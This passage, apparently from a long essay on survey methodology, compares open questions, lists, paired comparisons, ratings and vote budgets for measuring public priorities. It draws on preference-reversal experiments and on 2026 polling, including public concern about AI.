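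If many voters like this one answered both questions, basing each answer on a single reason, about 40% would write "immigration" and then choose the cost of living, while 13% would do the reverse. If the news had no effect on what came to mind, 23% would switch in each direction. Chance recall alone therefore produces equal switching both ways, and a difference between the formats makes one direction more common. It is a guess that seeing the names cancels the effect of the news, and whether it does probably depends on the issue.

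### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

The classic evidence of lopsided switching comes from gambling. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
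| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should ask more for it. The students chose the safer bet 51% of the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safer bet only 6% of the time. Economists and psychologists call this pattern preference reversal.

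Careless mistakes can't explain why the choices and prices disagree. Suppose a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and makes mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated p(1 − p) from how often each of the four combinations of choice and price occurred, and got 0.295. But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits.

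They argue that a seller starts from the amount the bet could win and adjusts it downwards. A $16 prize is easy to translate into a price, but a 67% chance of losing isn't, so people adjust too little and overprice the long shot. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, and they give more weight to the chance of winning. One student said he assessed the long shot differently when he priced it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

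The effect was weaker under more demanding conditions, but it still appeared. When 14 students played the bets for real money after careful coaching, they reversed their preference in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet and in 11% of the others. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report that gamblers in a Las Vegas casino also reversed their preferences.

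### Fewer casualties or lower costs

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, found a similar conflict when the decision was about public policy instead of bets. They told people that traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year in Israel and described two road-safety programmes. Programme X would cut yearly deaths to 500 and cost $55 million. Programme Y would cut them to 570 and cost $12 million. About two-thirds of the people who chose between them favoured X.

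Other people did a matching task, in which they saw the same programmes with one of the costs missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million for X would presumably think it a poor buy at its real cost of $55 million, so the researchers could infer that they favoured Y. At $40 million, they would be paying an extra $28 million to spare 70 more people, or $400,000 each, but X really costs an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each. By this measure, more than 90% favoured Y.

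Tversky and colleagues proposed the prominence hypothesis, that the more important attribute weighs more heavily in choice than in matching. Most people think lives matter more than money, which gives them a good enough reason to choose X, and one that is easy to defend. That reason doesn't help them in matching, where they have to write down a number and so must decide how much money a given number of lives is worth.

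This result counts against the claim by supporters of paired comparisons that a forced choice shows what people would give up. Most people chose the expensive programme, but when people had to work out the exchange themselves, nearly all the prices they wrote down implied that it cost too much. Someone who picks health over the economy in a survey may likewise be following a principle, without having considered how much economic growth they would give up for shorter waiting lists.

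### From bets and road safety to social issues

Tversky thought that perhaps the main finding that called for a constructive account of preference was that people's choices depend on how they are asked. The same lesson applies to open questions and paired comparisons, which are different ways of asking. A voter who names an issue without seeing any others is in a similar position to the student who priced the long shot differently when he saw it alone.

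The detailed explanations from the gambling experiments apply less well to questions about priorities. An open question about priorities doesn't ask for a price, so people have no prize to use as a starting point. News coverage could have a similar effect, but the gambling experiments didn't test that. Naming an issue also differs from matching, because the person doesn't have to balance one quantity against another.

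The prominence hypothesis also requires options with separate attributes, such as casualties and costs, and "immigration" and "health" have no set attributes. It applies more naturally to packages, like the imaginary candidates in Hanretty and colleagues' study. A voter might settle a difficult choice by picking the candidate who agrees with them on the issue they care about most, and the choices would then exaggerate that issue's weight. Asking people to divide a fixed budget would be closer to matching, and might give their other concerns a larger share.

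Lichtenstein and Slovic also chose bets with almost equal average payoffs, so a small influence can change which one people prefer. Many pairs of issues differ much more in how important people think they are. A change of format is unlikely to lead most people to rank graffiti above child hunger.

### Preferences that people discover

The economist Plott (1996) offered a rival account, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. He argued that people have consistent preferences but may not act on them when a task is new. With practice and enough reason to take care, they find out what they want, and the contradictions fade. He had already conceded in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that rational choice theory can fail direct tests, and that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

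Some experiments support him. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether had people price bets in an auction, with immediate feedback. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds the bids generally agreed with the choices. Other researchers made trades with people who contradicted themselves, so that each contradiction lost them money. These people soon stopped contradicting themselves and stayed consistent when they met new bets. Kim and Hoffman found a smaller effect in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* when they let people watch the bets being played before deciding. The usual reversals became less common but still outnumbered the opposite kind.

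In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden suspected that the auctions had produced some of this improvement. In Cox and Grether's auctions, the market price came from the low end of the sellers' prices, and people tend to move towards a price they have just seen. That would lower the inflated prices of long shots even if people had learned nothing about their own tastes. Loomes and colleagues therefore used the median price, which favours neither end, and ran each auction six times with 175 students. The table shows how many students reversed.

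| Auction | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

With practice, the selling prices became a little less lopsided, but the total number of preference reversals rose slightly in both kinds of auction. Practice did reduce another anomaly in the same experiment, the tendency to demand more for a bet than one would pay for it, so the students were evidently learning something.

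Even if Plott's hypothesis is right, it gives pollsters little reassurance, because survey respondents answer once or a few times, lose nothing by contradicting themselves and never see what would have happened if the government had followed their advice. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005), which applies the hypothesis to surveys used in public policy, distinguishes learning how a procedure works from learning one's own values. A person could get used to paired comparisons within a few minutes, but might need years, or the experience of having a relative in prison or on a pension, to find out whether they care more about prisons or pensions.

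### Issues people care about for years

A better objection is that some people do have lasting concerns. Political scientists call the people who care strongly about a particular issue an issue public. Zaller later added issue publics to his account of opinion, along with attitudes that he admitted his earlier model had overlooked because politicians find them harder to shape. Converse and Gregory Markus used repeated interviews with the same Americans between 1972 and 1976 and found that opinions on moral issues such as abortion were unusually stable.

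Zaller and Feldman's model allows for such people, because someone whose considerations all favour one side will give the same answer whichever ones they remember. The model also predicts steadier answers on "doorstep" issues, which people think about in everyday life, and Zaller and Feldman found some support for this in earlier research.

But people can hold a stable opinion about an issue without giving it a stable priority. Someone who has opposed abortion for forty years can rank the issue first in one election and sixth in the next. Evidence that people keep the same views is therefore only indirect evidence that their priorities last. More direct evidence requires asking the same people for their priorities repeatedly.

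### No ranking, or a loose one

The claim that people construct their priorities while answering has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, people have no ranking to measure, and a survey result reflects the question more than the public. In the weak form, people have a rough ranking. They know that some issues matter much more to them than others, but they are unsure how to order issues of similar importance, and the question format can change that order.

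Consistent answers within one format don't show whether people already had their priorities or formed them while answering, because the same question can lead someone to construct the same answer every time. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets all three times he was offered the choice. He had also priced both bets three times, asking 500, 650 and 550 points for the long shot and 400 each time for the safer bet. He ranked the bets the same way every time within each task, but the two tasks gave opposite orders.

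A more useful test would have people rate issues on a separate scale, then compare the two formats for pairs rated close together and pairs rated far apart. If the weak form is right, people should rank issues they rate far apart the same way in both formats, even weeks later, and most reversals should involve near ties. If the strong form is right, someone's answer in one format should do little to predict their answer in the other, however far apart the issues seem. If the gap between the formats closed with practice, without any hint about the right answer, that would support Plott's view.

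Studies of bets mostly support the weak form. *Preference Reversals* (Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2015) found that people take significantly longer over choices they later contradict, and could explain the results by imprecise preferences together with a tendency to overprice long shots. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) gave people the same pairs of bets repeatedly, and found that conflict between the bets' most noticeable features explained why their choices varied, while the difficulty of the task didn't. This looks more like people being torn between real considerations, as Zaller and Feldman supposed, than people having no basis for choosing.

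Researchers could also show people their two answers and ask which they stand by. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this with 11 students whose answers had conflicted. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing how a trader could exploit them, while two insisted that both answers were right. But the interviewers were pressing them to be consistent, so the changes may show only that the students gave in.

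Daniel Kahneman described gentler versions in emails that Sugden (2024) published in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. In one problem, people imagine losing a theatre ticket, or the same amount of cash, and say whether they would still pay to see the play. People who first refused to replace a lost ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost cash, while those who considered the cash first stayed with their decision to pay. People seemed to recognise one of the answers as closer to what they wanted. But people were "dumbfounded" when Kahneman and Tversky showed them that they had made conflicting choices about a disease, depending on whether the question counted lives saved or lives lost, and they had no sense of which choice was the true one.

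Kahneman's observations were informal, but a pollster could easily repeat the exercise with immigration and the cost of living. If most people who had switched settled on their answer from the same format, regardless of which format came first, that format would probably be the better measure of their priorities. If they were dumbfounded, the strong form of this view would be right about that pair of issues, even if the same people had no trouble ranking others.

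## Experiments on what moves the top answer

The explanations so far give different causes for the gap, and an experiment can distinguish between them only if it changes one thing at a time. Moving from an open question to paired comparisons changes at least four things: people see a list, the researcher decides what is on it, people have to choose between its items, and the researcher counts the answers differently. The wording also has to stay fixed, since Yeager and colleagues got a different top answer by changing the wording alone. Most experiments cover only part of the move from an open question to paired comparisons.

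### Adding a list

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran the classic experiments in the 1970s, giving one random group an open question and another the same question with a list of answers. *The Open and Closed Question* (1979) reports the experiment about jobs that *Wiki surveys* describes, in which most of the open answers fell outside the researchers' five options.

The format also mattered when people were asked to name the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. Dewey reports in *Other Problems with Polls* that 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6% gave that answer in their own words. So more than half of the people who saw the list picked an answer they probably would not have written.

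The list may not have changed what respondents valued. Someone who would have written "a good education" may have chosen the closest option because that answer wasn't listed. Others might have left independent thinking out of an open answer because they took it for granted or assumed the question was about school subjects, whereas a list makes clear what kind of answer the researcher wants.

Schuman and Presser tested the first explanation by rebuilding the list about jobs from common open answers and running the experiment again. If the formats had differed only because people were settling for second best, the results should now have nearly agreed. They were closer but still different. Some difference could remain even if the list had no effect on anyone's priorities. When someone writes "satisfying work", a coder has to guess whether they mean a feeling of accomplishment or pleasant colleagues,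 whereas someone choosing from a list makes that decision themselves. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Schuman and Presser's book on their experiments advises survey designers to start with open questions and test a lot.

After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked American voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. The economy came first in both versions of the question, with 58% when people chose from a list of five issues and 35% when they answered freely. Most of the difference came from unlisted answers, which 43% of people gave in the open version and 8% gave in the list version, where they could still volunteer one. Excluding those answers, the economy had at least 61% of the rest in the open version and at least 63% in the list version. Offering a list made people less likely to give unlisted answers, but there is little sign that it helped the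 economy against the other four issues.

A list can also change the order. Napolitan News Service (2025) published two surveys of American voters, two days apart, about the most important issue. The first asked 2,000 voters an open question, and the second gave 1,000 voters a list. Democrats put the economy first both times. In their open answers, politics came second with 28% and social issues third with 9%, so health care can't have had more than 9%. With the list, health care came second with 24%, just behind the economy with 26%. The surveys weren't random halves of one sample, but a gap of 15 points or more is much larger than chance would normally produce.

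### Changing what is on the list

In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Schuman and Jacqueline Scott deliberately listed four problems that Americans rarely named unprompted as the country's most important: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. Only 2.4% of people who answered without the list named any of the four. Among those who saw it, 60% chose one of them, even though the question invited them to name a different problem if they preferred. The quality of public schools alone was chosen by 32%.

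Most people chose from the list even when they could name a different problem, which a standard paired comparison doesn't let them do. If Schuman and Scott had paired these four problems with each other, public schools would presumably have won, and the result would have looked as decisive as a win over unemployment and crime.

They found something similar when they asked about the most important events and changes of the previous fifty years. About 1% of people volunteered the invention of the computer, but about 30% chose it from a list, putting it ahead of the Second World War. People may not have thought of an invention as an "event" until they saw one on the list.

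Leaving an option off the list has the opposite effect, as the Opinium test showed for the cost of living. Schuman and Presser found this by accident during the severe winter of early 1977. Many people who answered their open question about the country's problems named energy shortages, but hardly anyone who saw the closed list, which omitted them, brought them up.

Adding options can also move an issue out of first place. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts choose the issue that Congress should make a top priority. In February 2026, threats to democracy led with 23%, followed by government corruption with 18% and the cost of living with 14%. By May, the list had seven more issues, and threats to democracy had fallen to third with 12%, behind the cost of living (16%) and corruption (15%).

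Two of the new options were the integrity of elections (5%) and reining in government overreach (6%). Together with threats to democracy they total 23%, the same share that threats to democracy had in February. Its supporters may have split between three versions of the same worry, though the match may be partly luck, because Navigator also changed the districts it surveyed and three months had passed. These figures don't show that voters had become less worried about democracy.

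Listing an issue as an answer option doesn't always make people more likely to choose it. In the 1980s, many Americans told pollsters that they feared nuclear war, yet few named it as the country's most important problem. *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) tested whether the open format explained the rare mentions and found that it didn't. People can fear nuclear war and still consider unemployment more pressing.

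People may rarely mention an issue because they have forgotten it or because they rank it below others. Schuman and Scott's list can't show which was true of public schools, because it contained no strong rivals. A fairer test would compare schools with the problems people name most often.

### Rating issues without choosing between them

Comparing an open question with ratings shows how a list can affect answers when respondents don't have to choose between its items. KFF, an American health policy organisation, made this comparison in *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* (2012), before that year's presidential election. One group of voters named the most important issue in their own words, and a separate group rated nine issues. The table shows the results for likely voters.

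| Issue | Named it in their own words | Rated it "extremely important" |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 59% | 52% |
| Health care | 21% | 37% for the health reform law, 36% for Medicare |
| Foreign policy | 18% | Seventh of the nine issues |
| The deficit | 8% | 38% |
| Taxes | 5% | 34% |

The economy came first in both the open answers and the ratings. Foreign policy came third in the open answers but seventh in the ratings, while the deficit moved up in the ratings to become one of the contenders for second place. Among Republicans, 58% rated the deficit extremely important, but only 12% named it in the open answers.

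The two groups were different people, and everyone could have been consistent. Even if all of the 18% who named foreign policy had rated it extremely important, it would still have finished well below the deficit, which many people thought extremely important but few put first.

The timing of the interviews probably led more people to name foreign policy in the open answers. KFF interviewed both groups over the same six days, and the presidential candidates debated foreign policy on the fifth. The debate therefore explains the gap between the groups only if it affected what people volunteered more than how they rated the issues. That is plausible, since people answering freely depend more on what comes to mind. Health care's position is also hard to compare, because KFF put all health care answers in one category but split the subject in two for the ratings.

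Differences between groups of voters were more consistent across the two formats than the order of issues was. In the ratings, 50% of people aged 65 and over called Medicare extremely important, compared with 32% of younger voters. In the open answers, about 10% of older voters and 1% of younger ones named it. A campaign could have learned from either format that older voters cared more about Medicare, but not how Medicare ranked against other issues.

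Gallup's recent polls show an even larger gap for health care. In September 2026, 3% of Americans named it when Gallup asked for the most important problem facing the country. The next month, Gallup asked registered voters how important each issue was to their vote in the midterm elections, and health care was among the top three, with the economy and the war in Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Half of the 1,057 voters called health care extremely important, the same share as for the economy (UA.News, *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*). The format can't explain the whole gap, because one question was about the country's problems and the other was about people's own votes.

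### Counting the same answers differently

In Navigator's February survey, the top issue depended on whether Navigator counted second choices. The 1,500 voters each gave a first and a second choice. Threats to democracy led corruption by 23% to 18% in first choices, but corruption led by 36% to 33% when Navigator added the second choices. The people, list and answers were the same, so only the counting can have changed the order. Corruption's three-point lead could be due to chance, and another sample might have kept threats to democracy first. A pollster could still have truthfully reported either issue as these voters' top concern.

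Open questions can also collect more than one answer. AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 American adults to name the five most important problems for the government to work on in 2026. Health care was among the leading subjects, along with the economy, immigration and personal finance. In Gallup's monthly polls from March to September 2026, only 2% to 4% of people mentioned health care. The two questions also differ in wording, but the contrast suggests that many people would mention health care if they could give a few more answers.

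Anthropologists use a fuller version of this method called free listing, in which people list everything they can think of on a subject. A common score, Smith's index, gives more weight to items that people mention early:

score = (L − r + 1)/L

L is the length of a person's list and r is the item's position on it. The first item on a list of four scores 1, the second 0.75 and the last 0.25. An omitted item scores 0, and the researcher averages the scores over everyone. Suppose 100 people each list four issues. Immigration is first on 40 lists, the cost of living is second on 70, and neither issue appears anywhere else. Immigration scores 0.40 and the cost of living scores 0.53, so the cost of living ranks first even though nobody listed it first and the researcher never showed anyone a list or a pair.

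### Asking the same people in more than one format

Very few studies have put an open question and paired comparisons to the same people about the same subject. Lei and colleagues came close by having students write answers and then rank the themes, but the two questions were about different subjects. Anthropologists often use free lists to choose items for a later ranking task, and health researchers often collect patients' suggestions before a vote. In both fields, the first stage usually supplies the items for the second, so researchers have little reason to check whether each person's first answer also ranks first in the second.

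The Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life, a medical interview, already collects much of the data needed to test whether the first thing that comes to mind is also the most important. Patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them, say how well each is going, and weight the five against each other. The test would compare the first area each patient names with the one they weight most heavily. It would also separate importance from how badly things are going. Wlezien argued that questions about problems combine the two. But the comparison wouldn't show what happens when a list includes something the patient hadn't thought of.

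Studies that give the same people several tasks more often compare one closed task with another. In 2018, the research organisation NORC tested a survey for JUST Capital, which studies what Americans expect of companies. *Evaluating Respondent Burden for Maxdiff Questions*, by Gleicher, Fontes and colleagues, describes the test. Twenty-two people prioritised seven aspects of a company's conduct, such as its treatment of workers, in three ways: ranking them, dividing money between them and completing a best-worst task. The order of the tasks varied. Another 41 people did similar tasks with more detailed lists.

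For the seven aspects, best-worst scaling took an average of 209 seconds, compared with 75 for ranking and 83 for dividing money. But it showed people the same items repeatedly, and the time per item was about the same in all three tasks. People rated the difficulty of best-worst scaling at 2.5 out of 5, against 1.9 for ranking and 2.2 for dividing money. Their most common complaint about any of the tasks was having to choose between two things they considered equally important. The researchers studied effort and didn't compare the priorities the three tasks produced.

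Ruia's *MaxDiff for Message and Policy Testing* reports that best-worst scaling performed well compared with ranking, rating scales and experiments for choosing political messages. This is encouraging for campaigns, but choosing a persuasive message is different from deciding which problem matters most. The study came from Data for Progress and Priorities USA, which both have a practical interest in the method.

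Krivulin, Prinkov and Gladkikh (2022), in *Using pairwise comparisons to determine consumer preferences in hotel selection*, used a design that could be adapted to public priorities. Their 202 respondents rated and ranked six criteria for choosing a hotel, including location, cost and free breakfast. They also compared the criteria in pairs, judging how many times more important one was than the other. Six criteria make only 15 pairs, so one person can judge them all, and a researcher can compare the order calculated from each person's pairwise judgments with the order that person gave directly.

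The calculation itself can cause differences. Suppose someone calls location twice as important as cost, cost three times as important as breakfast, and location four times as important as breakfast. The first two answers imply that location is six times as important as breakfast, so the third conflicts with them. One common method multiplies each criterion's ratios together, counting its ratio with itself as 1, and takes the cube root because there are three criteria:

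- location: (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2.00
- cost: (1/2 × 1 × 3)^(1/3) = 1.14
- breakfast: (1/4 × 1/3 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.44

As shares of the total, these are about 56%, 32% and 12%. Other methods resolve such conflicts differently, and Krivulin and colleagues warn that different methods can give contradictory results. A study that compares the same person's direct and paired rankings therefore needs to check that any difference between them doesn't depend on the formula used to calculate the paired ranking.

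For longer lists of issues, *Measuring Individual-level Issue Importance with Repeated Binary-choice Questions* proposes a statistical model that uses each person's repeated choices between two issues to estimate how important each issue is to them. A researcher could compare these estimates with the person's earlier open-ended answers.

An experiment could also separate the effects of the list, the pairs and the counting by adding them one at a time. Suppose a researcher builds a short list from people's open answers and gives the first three questions to comparable groups, with these invented results:

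| Method | Immigration | Cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 30% name it | 20% name it |
| One choice from the list | 28% choose it | 27% choose it |
| All pairs, counting the issue each person chooses most often | 26% | 30% |
| The same pairs, counting win rates | 45% | 68% |

Showing the list cuts immigration's lead by nine points, from ten to one. Asking about pairs cuts it by another five, leaving a four-point deficit. The last row uses the same answers as the third, so any difference in order between those two rows would come only from how the answers are counted. The last row's percentages aren't comparable with those in the other rows.

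### AI as a public issue in 2026

Polls on AI in 2026 gave results that look contradictory. When Gallup asked Americans in September to name the country's most important problem, 1% gave an answer about computers and technology. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports that 79% of people Blue Rose Research surveyed in March were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. The firm recruits people through online panels and tests which messages increase support for Democrats.

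Other open questions don't suggest that Gallup missed a large group of people who would name AI. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked voters which one issue they most wanted to hear candidates for Congress talk about. The economy led with 29%, and AI didn't reach 4%.

Putting AI on a list made little difference when people could choose only one issue. Navigator's May list included AI among 23 issues, and 1% chose it first. Counting second choices raised this to 2%. This resembles the result for nuclear war more than the one for public schools, because few people chose AI even when they could see it next to more popular issues.

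A larger share of people rate AI as important when they don't have to choose between issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an October AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy.

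| Poll in 2026 | What people answered | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Open question about the country's most important problem | 1% named computers or technology |
| Navigator Research, May | One choice from 23 issues | 1% |
| Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | Importance of 39 issues | 29th |
| Pew Research Center, published in October | Separate ratings of 16 issues | 44% called it very important, 11th |
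| Blue Rose Research, March | Concern about the lack of a government plan for AI job losses | 79% |

The percentages vary widely, but AI ranked in roughly the bottom third of issues each time. It was above 5 of the 15 other issues in Pew's ratings and 10 of the other 38 in Blue Rose's list. In Navigator's first and second choices combined, it was above 4 of the other 22 and tied with 3. None of these polls supports the idea that including AI on a list would be enough to make it the top issue.

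People could be concerned about AI job losses without being any less concerned about prices, so the 79% does not show how the two rank. Answers to Blue Rose's questions also suggest that mentioning AI increases the concern people express. In the same survey, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing one for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high, since it includes concern about losing a job to AI. The four-point difference is larger than chance would normally produce among 6,594 people.

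Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that half of 5,062 adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. More were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods (73%) and of gas and energy (74%).

Gallup's 1% may slightly understate concern about AI. A coder could put "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, but that category had only 1% of answers in September, so moving all of them to AI would make little difference. Someone worried about AI might also answer "the economy".

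The open question is also a poor way to detect early growth in concern. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people, so the published figure would stay at 1% if the number naming an issue rose from six to fourteen. Blue Rose reports that AI rose in importance more than any other issue over a year. That could be true even though Gallup's figure for AI never exceeded 1% between March and September.

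Blue Rose doesn't explain how people ranked the 39 issues, so its ranking can't serve as evidence about paired comparisons. Nor can anybody tell how much of the difference between AI's two ranks, 29th of 39 and 11th of 16, comes from the format. AI's rank also depends on the other issues on each list, since AI would place above more of them if many were minor.

The samples also differ. Gallup's open question and the AP-NORC poll were put to adults in general, Pew's ratings came from registered voters, and Navigator surveyed likely voters in competitive districts. In Pew's ratings, 54% of supporters of Democratic candidates called AI very important, compared with 34% of supporters of Republicans, so a sample with more Democrats would produce a higher figure. Together the polls show that many people worry about AI and few put it first. They can't show whether someone who wrote "the cost of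 living" would choose AI over health care or immigration in a paired comparison.

AI's position may also depend on which part of the subject a poll names. EconoTimes reports that 72% of people in a Quinnipiac University poll opposed an AI data centre in their community. Yet in a Gallup survey, only 30% of voters called the building of data centres extremely important to their vote. Climate change ranked lowest of the survey's 11 issues, at 29%.

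## Which answers predict what people choose

Governments and companies ask about priorities partly because they expect people to act on them by voting, complaining or spending money. If one format measured priorities better, its answers should predict later choices better and change less when researchers ask the same people again. Researchers can test this without first deciding what "importance" means. Few studies have compared open and closed questions this way, and the best evidence compares closed formats with each other.

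### Swiss investors and sustainable funds

The most relevant experiment was a 2021 survey of 3,059 Swiss retail investors, who invest their own savings. Wekhof (2026) describes it in *Open- versus Closed-Ended Elicitation in Surveys*, an entry in a public register of economic experiments. Each investor described their investment priorities in their own words and also ticked priorities on a checklist. A computer randomly chose the order, and 1,565 people wrote first while 1,494 ticked first. Everyone then made a hypothetical choice between two portfolios that differed in sustainability and management fees.

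Wekhof's main measure is the "value–action gap", the share of respondents who say sustainability is important but don't choose the sustainable portfolio. He defines a similar gap for low fees. The entry gives no results for either format and lists no paper.

Even with results, the format with the smaller gap would not necessarily be the better predictor, because people can tick many items on a checklist but usually write down only a few. In this invented example, 1,000 investors answer in both formats and 500 choose the sustainable portfolio:

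| | Written answers | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People who call sustainability important | 250 | 600 |
| Of those, how many choose the sustainable portfolio | 175 (70%) | 360 (60%) |
| Of the others, how many choose it | 325 (43%) | 140 (35%) |
| Value–action gap, as a share of everyone | 7.5% | 24% |
| Choices predicted correctly | 60% | 62% |

The checklist's gap is more than three times as large as the gap for written answers, but the checklist predicts slightly more of the choices. The gap for written answers is small mainly because few people mention sustainability in them. A fair comparison also has to count the people who chose sustainability without calling it important.

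The random order matters because answering open questions first influences people's answers to closed ones, as Baburajan and colleagues found in earlier research. The cleanest comparison therefore uses only the question each investor answered first. Comparing the two groups' written answers would also show whether seeing a list makes people write things they don't act on.

*Sustainable Finance Literacy and the Determinants of Sustainable Investing* (Filippini, Leippold and Wekhof, 2022), apparently based on the same survey, gives a hint of what the results might look like. It tested investors' knowledge of sustainable investments with multiple-choice questions and a written answer. The two scores were only weakly correlated, but they were equally associated with owning sustainable products, which 27% of investors said they owned. Men scored higher than women on the multiple-choice questions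 but not on the written one. Each format seems to have picked up knowledge that the other missed, so a researcher would do better to use both.

But knowing about sustainable funds isn't the same as prioritizing them, and people may have learned about them by buying one. Everyone in the sample had experience with a voluntary pension plan and more than half had a university degree, so they may have found it easier than most people to write about investing.

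The options a closed question offers can also affect how well it predicts. *Question Design Matters* describes an experiment in which 5,175 Americans said how far ahead they plan their finances. One list of options ran from less than a week to longer than next year, another from a month or less to more than ten years, and a third from a year or less to more than twenty. People reported shorter horizons when they saw the shortest list. The middle list produced the answers most like those to an open question and had better predictive validity. This supports using answers to an open question to write the options for a closed one, even if the closed question is then used for the prediction.

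### A limited budget of votes

In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) compared three closed methods by how well they predicted political acts. In October 2018, they randomly assigned 3,551 American adults to one of the methods and asked for their views on ten policies, including gun control, a border wall and a $15 minimum wage.

The first group used a rating scale to say whether they favoured or opposed each policy a little, moderately or a great deal. The second group did the same and also rated how important each issue was to them personally, from 1 to 5. The researchers then multiplied the two answers. The third group had 100 credits to buy votes for or against the policies. One vote on a policy cost 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and so on, up to ten votes for 100 credits.

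Someone could buy six votes on abortion (36 credits), five on gun control (25), four on the minimum wage (16), three each on the wall and parental leave (9 each), two on the environment (4) and one on equal pay (1), which uses up the budget. A seventh vote on abortion would take another 13 credits, which they could free up by giving up all their votes on the wall and the environment.

The rising price is meant to make the number of votes reflect how much people care. If every vote cost one credit, someone who cared most about abortion could get the most from the budget by spending all of it there. Instead, the nth vote on a policy costs 2n − 1 credits, so the credits for another vote on a favourite issue are eventually better spent on a first vote on something else. Someone who values votes on abortion three times as much as votes on the wall should buy roughly three times as many. Few people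 probably work this out exactly, and the researchers don't know whether the rising price helps or whether any fixed budget would do as well.

After giving their opinions, people learned that 40 of them would win $100 and decided whether they would give some of it to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could comment on real bills about abortion and the minimum wage, and the researchers sent the comments to the Senate committees considering the bills. They used the length of each comment to measure the writer's effort.

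The table shows how much better the second and third methods did than the rating scale alone. The figures are the differences in people's actions between the bottom and top of each scale, in standard deviations. For the comments, the bottom of the scale means no preference either way.

| Act | Rating plus personal importance | Budget of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Donating to a group on either side of gun control | +0.20 | +0.59 |
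| Donating to a group on either side of immigration | +0.19 | +0.37 |
| Writing about the abortion bill | +0.38 | +0.68 |
| Writing about the minimum wage bill | +0.08 | +0.03 |

For gun control, the improvement of 0.59 corresponds to about $20 in donations. For the abortion bill, the improvement of 0.68 corresponds to about 60 extra characters, or roughly one short sentence. The budget made almost no difference for the minimum wage, with a gain of 0.03. That is hard to reconcile with Cavaillé and colleagues' statement that the budget's coefficients were at least twice the rating scale's on every task in the second survey.

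The budget predicted clearly better than the combined ratings only for the gun donations. Across the tasks in the second survey, the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance, partly because fewer people took part. Adding one question about personal importance may therefore be enough for many surveys, and it is easier to explain than a budget.

Some of the budget's success comes from spreading people out along the scale. Most people who rated gun control supported it strongly, so the top of that scale included both committed campaigners and people who would never donate. The top of the budget scale was seven or more votes, which took at least 49 of the 100 credits, so that group was probably smaller and keener. Comparing them with people at the other end is bound to show a larger difference in behaviour. But the researchers found that the noise in the results grew along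 with the signal, so the budget may be only slightly better at predicting what any one person will do.

Spreading a budget of votes reveals differences that ratings can hide. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women on the rating scale, so the ratings were a poor guide to who would benefit. With the vote budget, the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes people gave to equal pay. However, this method required a 90-second training video, and 6% of people gave up, compared with 1% for the other methods.

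### Ranked priorities and votes

A survey can also force people to choose by asking them to rank their top few issues. Hare and Lupton did this in American election surveys in 2016 and 2018, reported in *Priority Voting* (2024). They told people that all the issues were important, then asked them to rank the four that mattered most in choosing a candidate. The 2016 survey listed 16 issues, which make 120 pairs. A person's top four show which issue matters more to them in 54 of those pairs. Six of these are pairs of chosen issues, and the other 48 pair a chosen issue with one left out.

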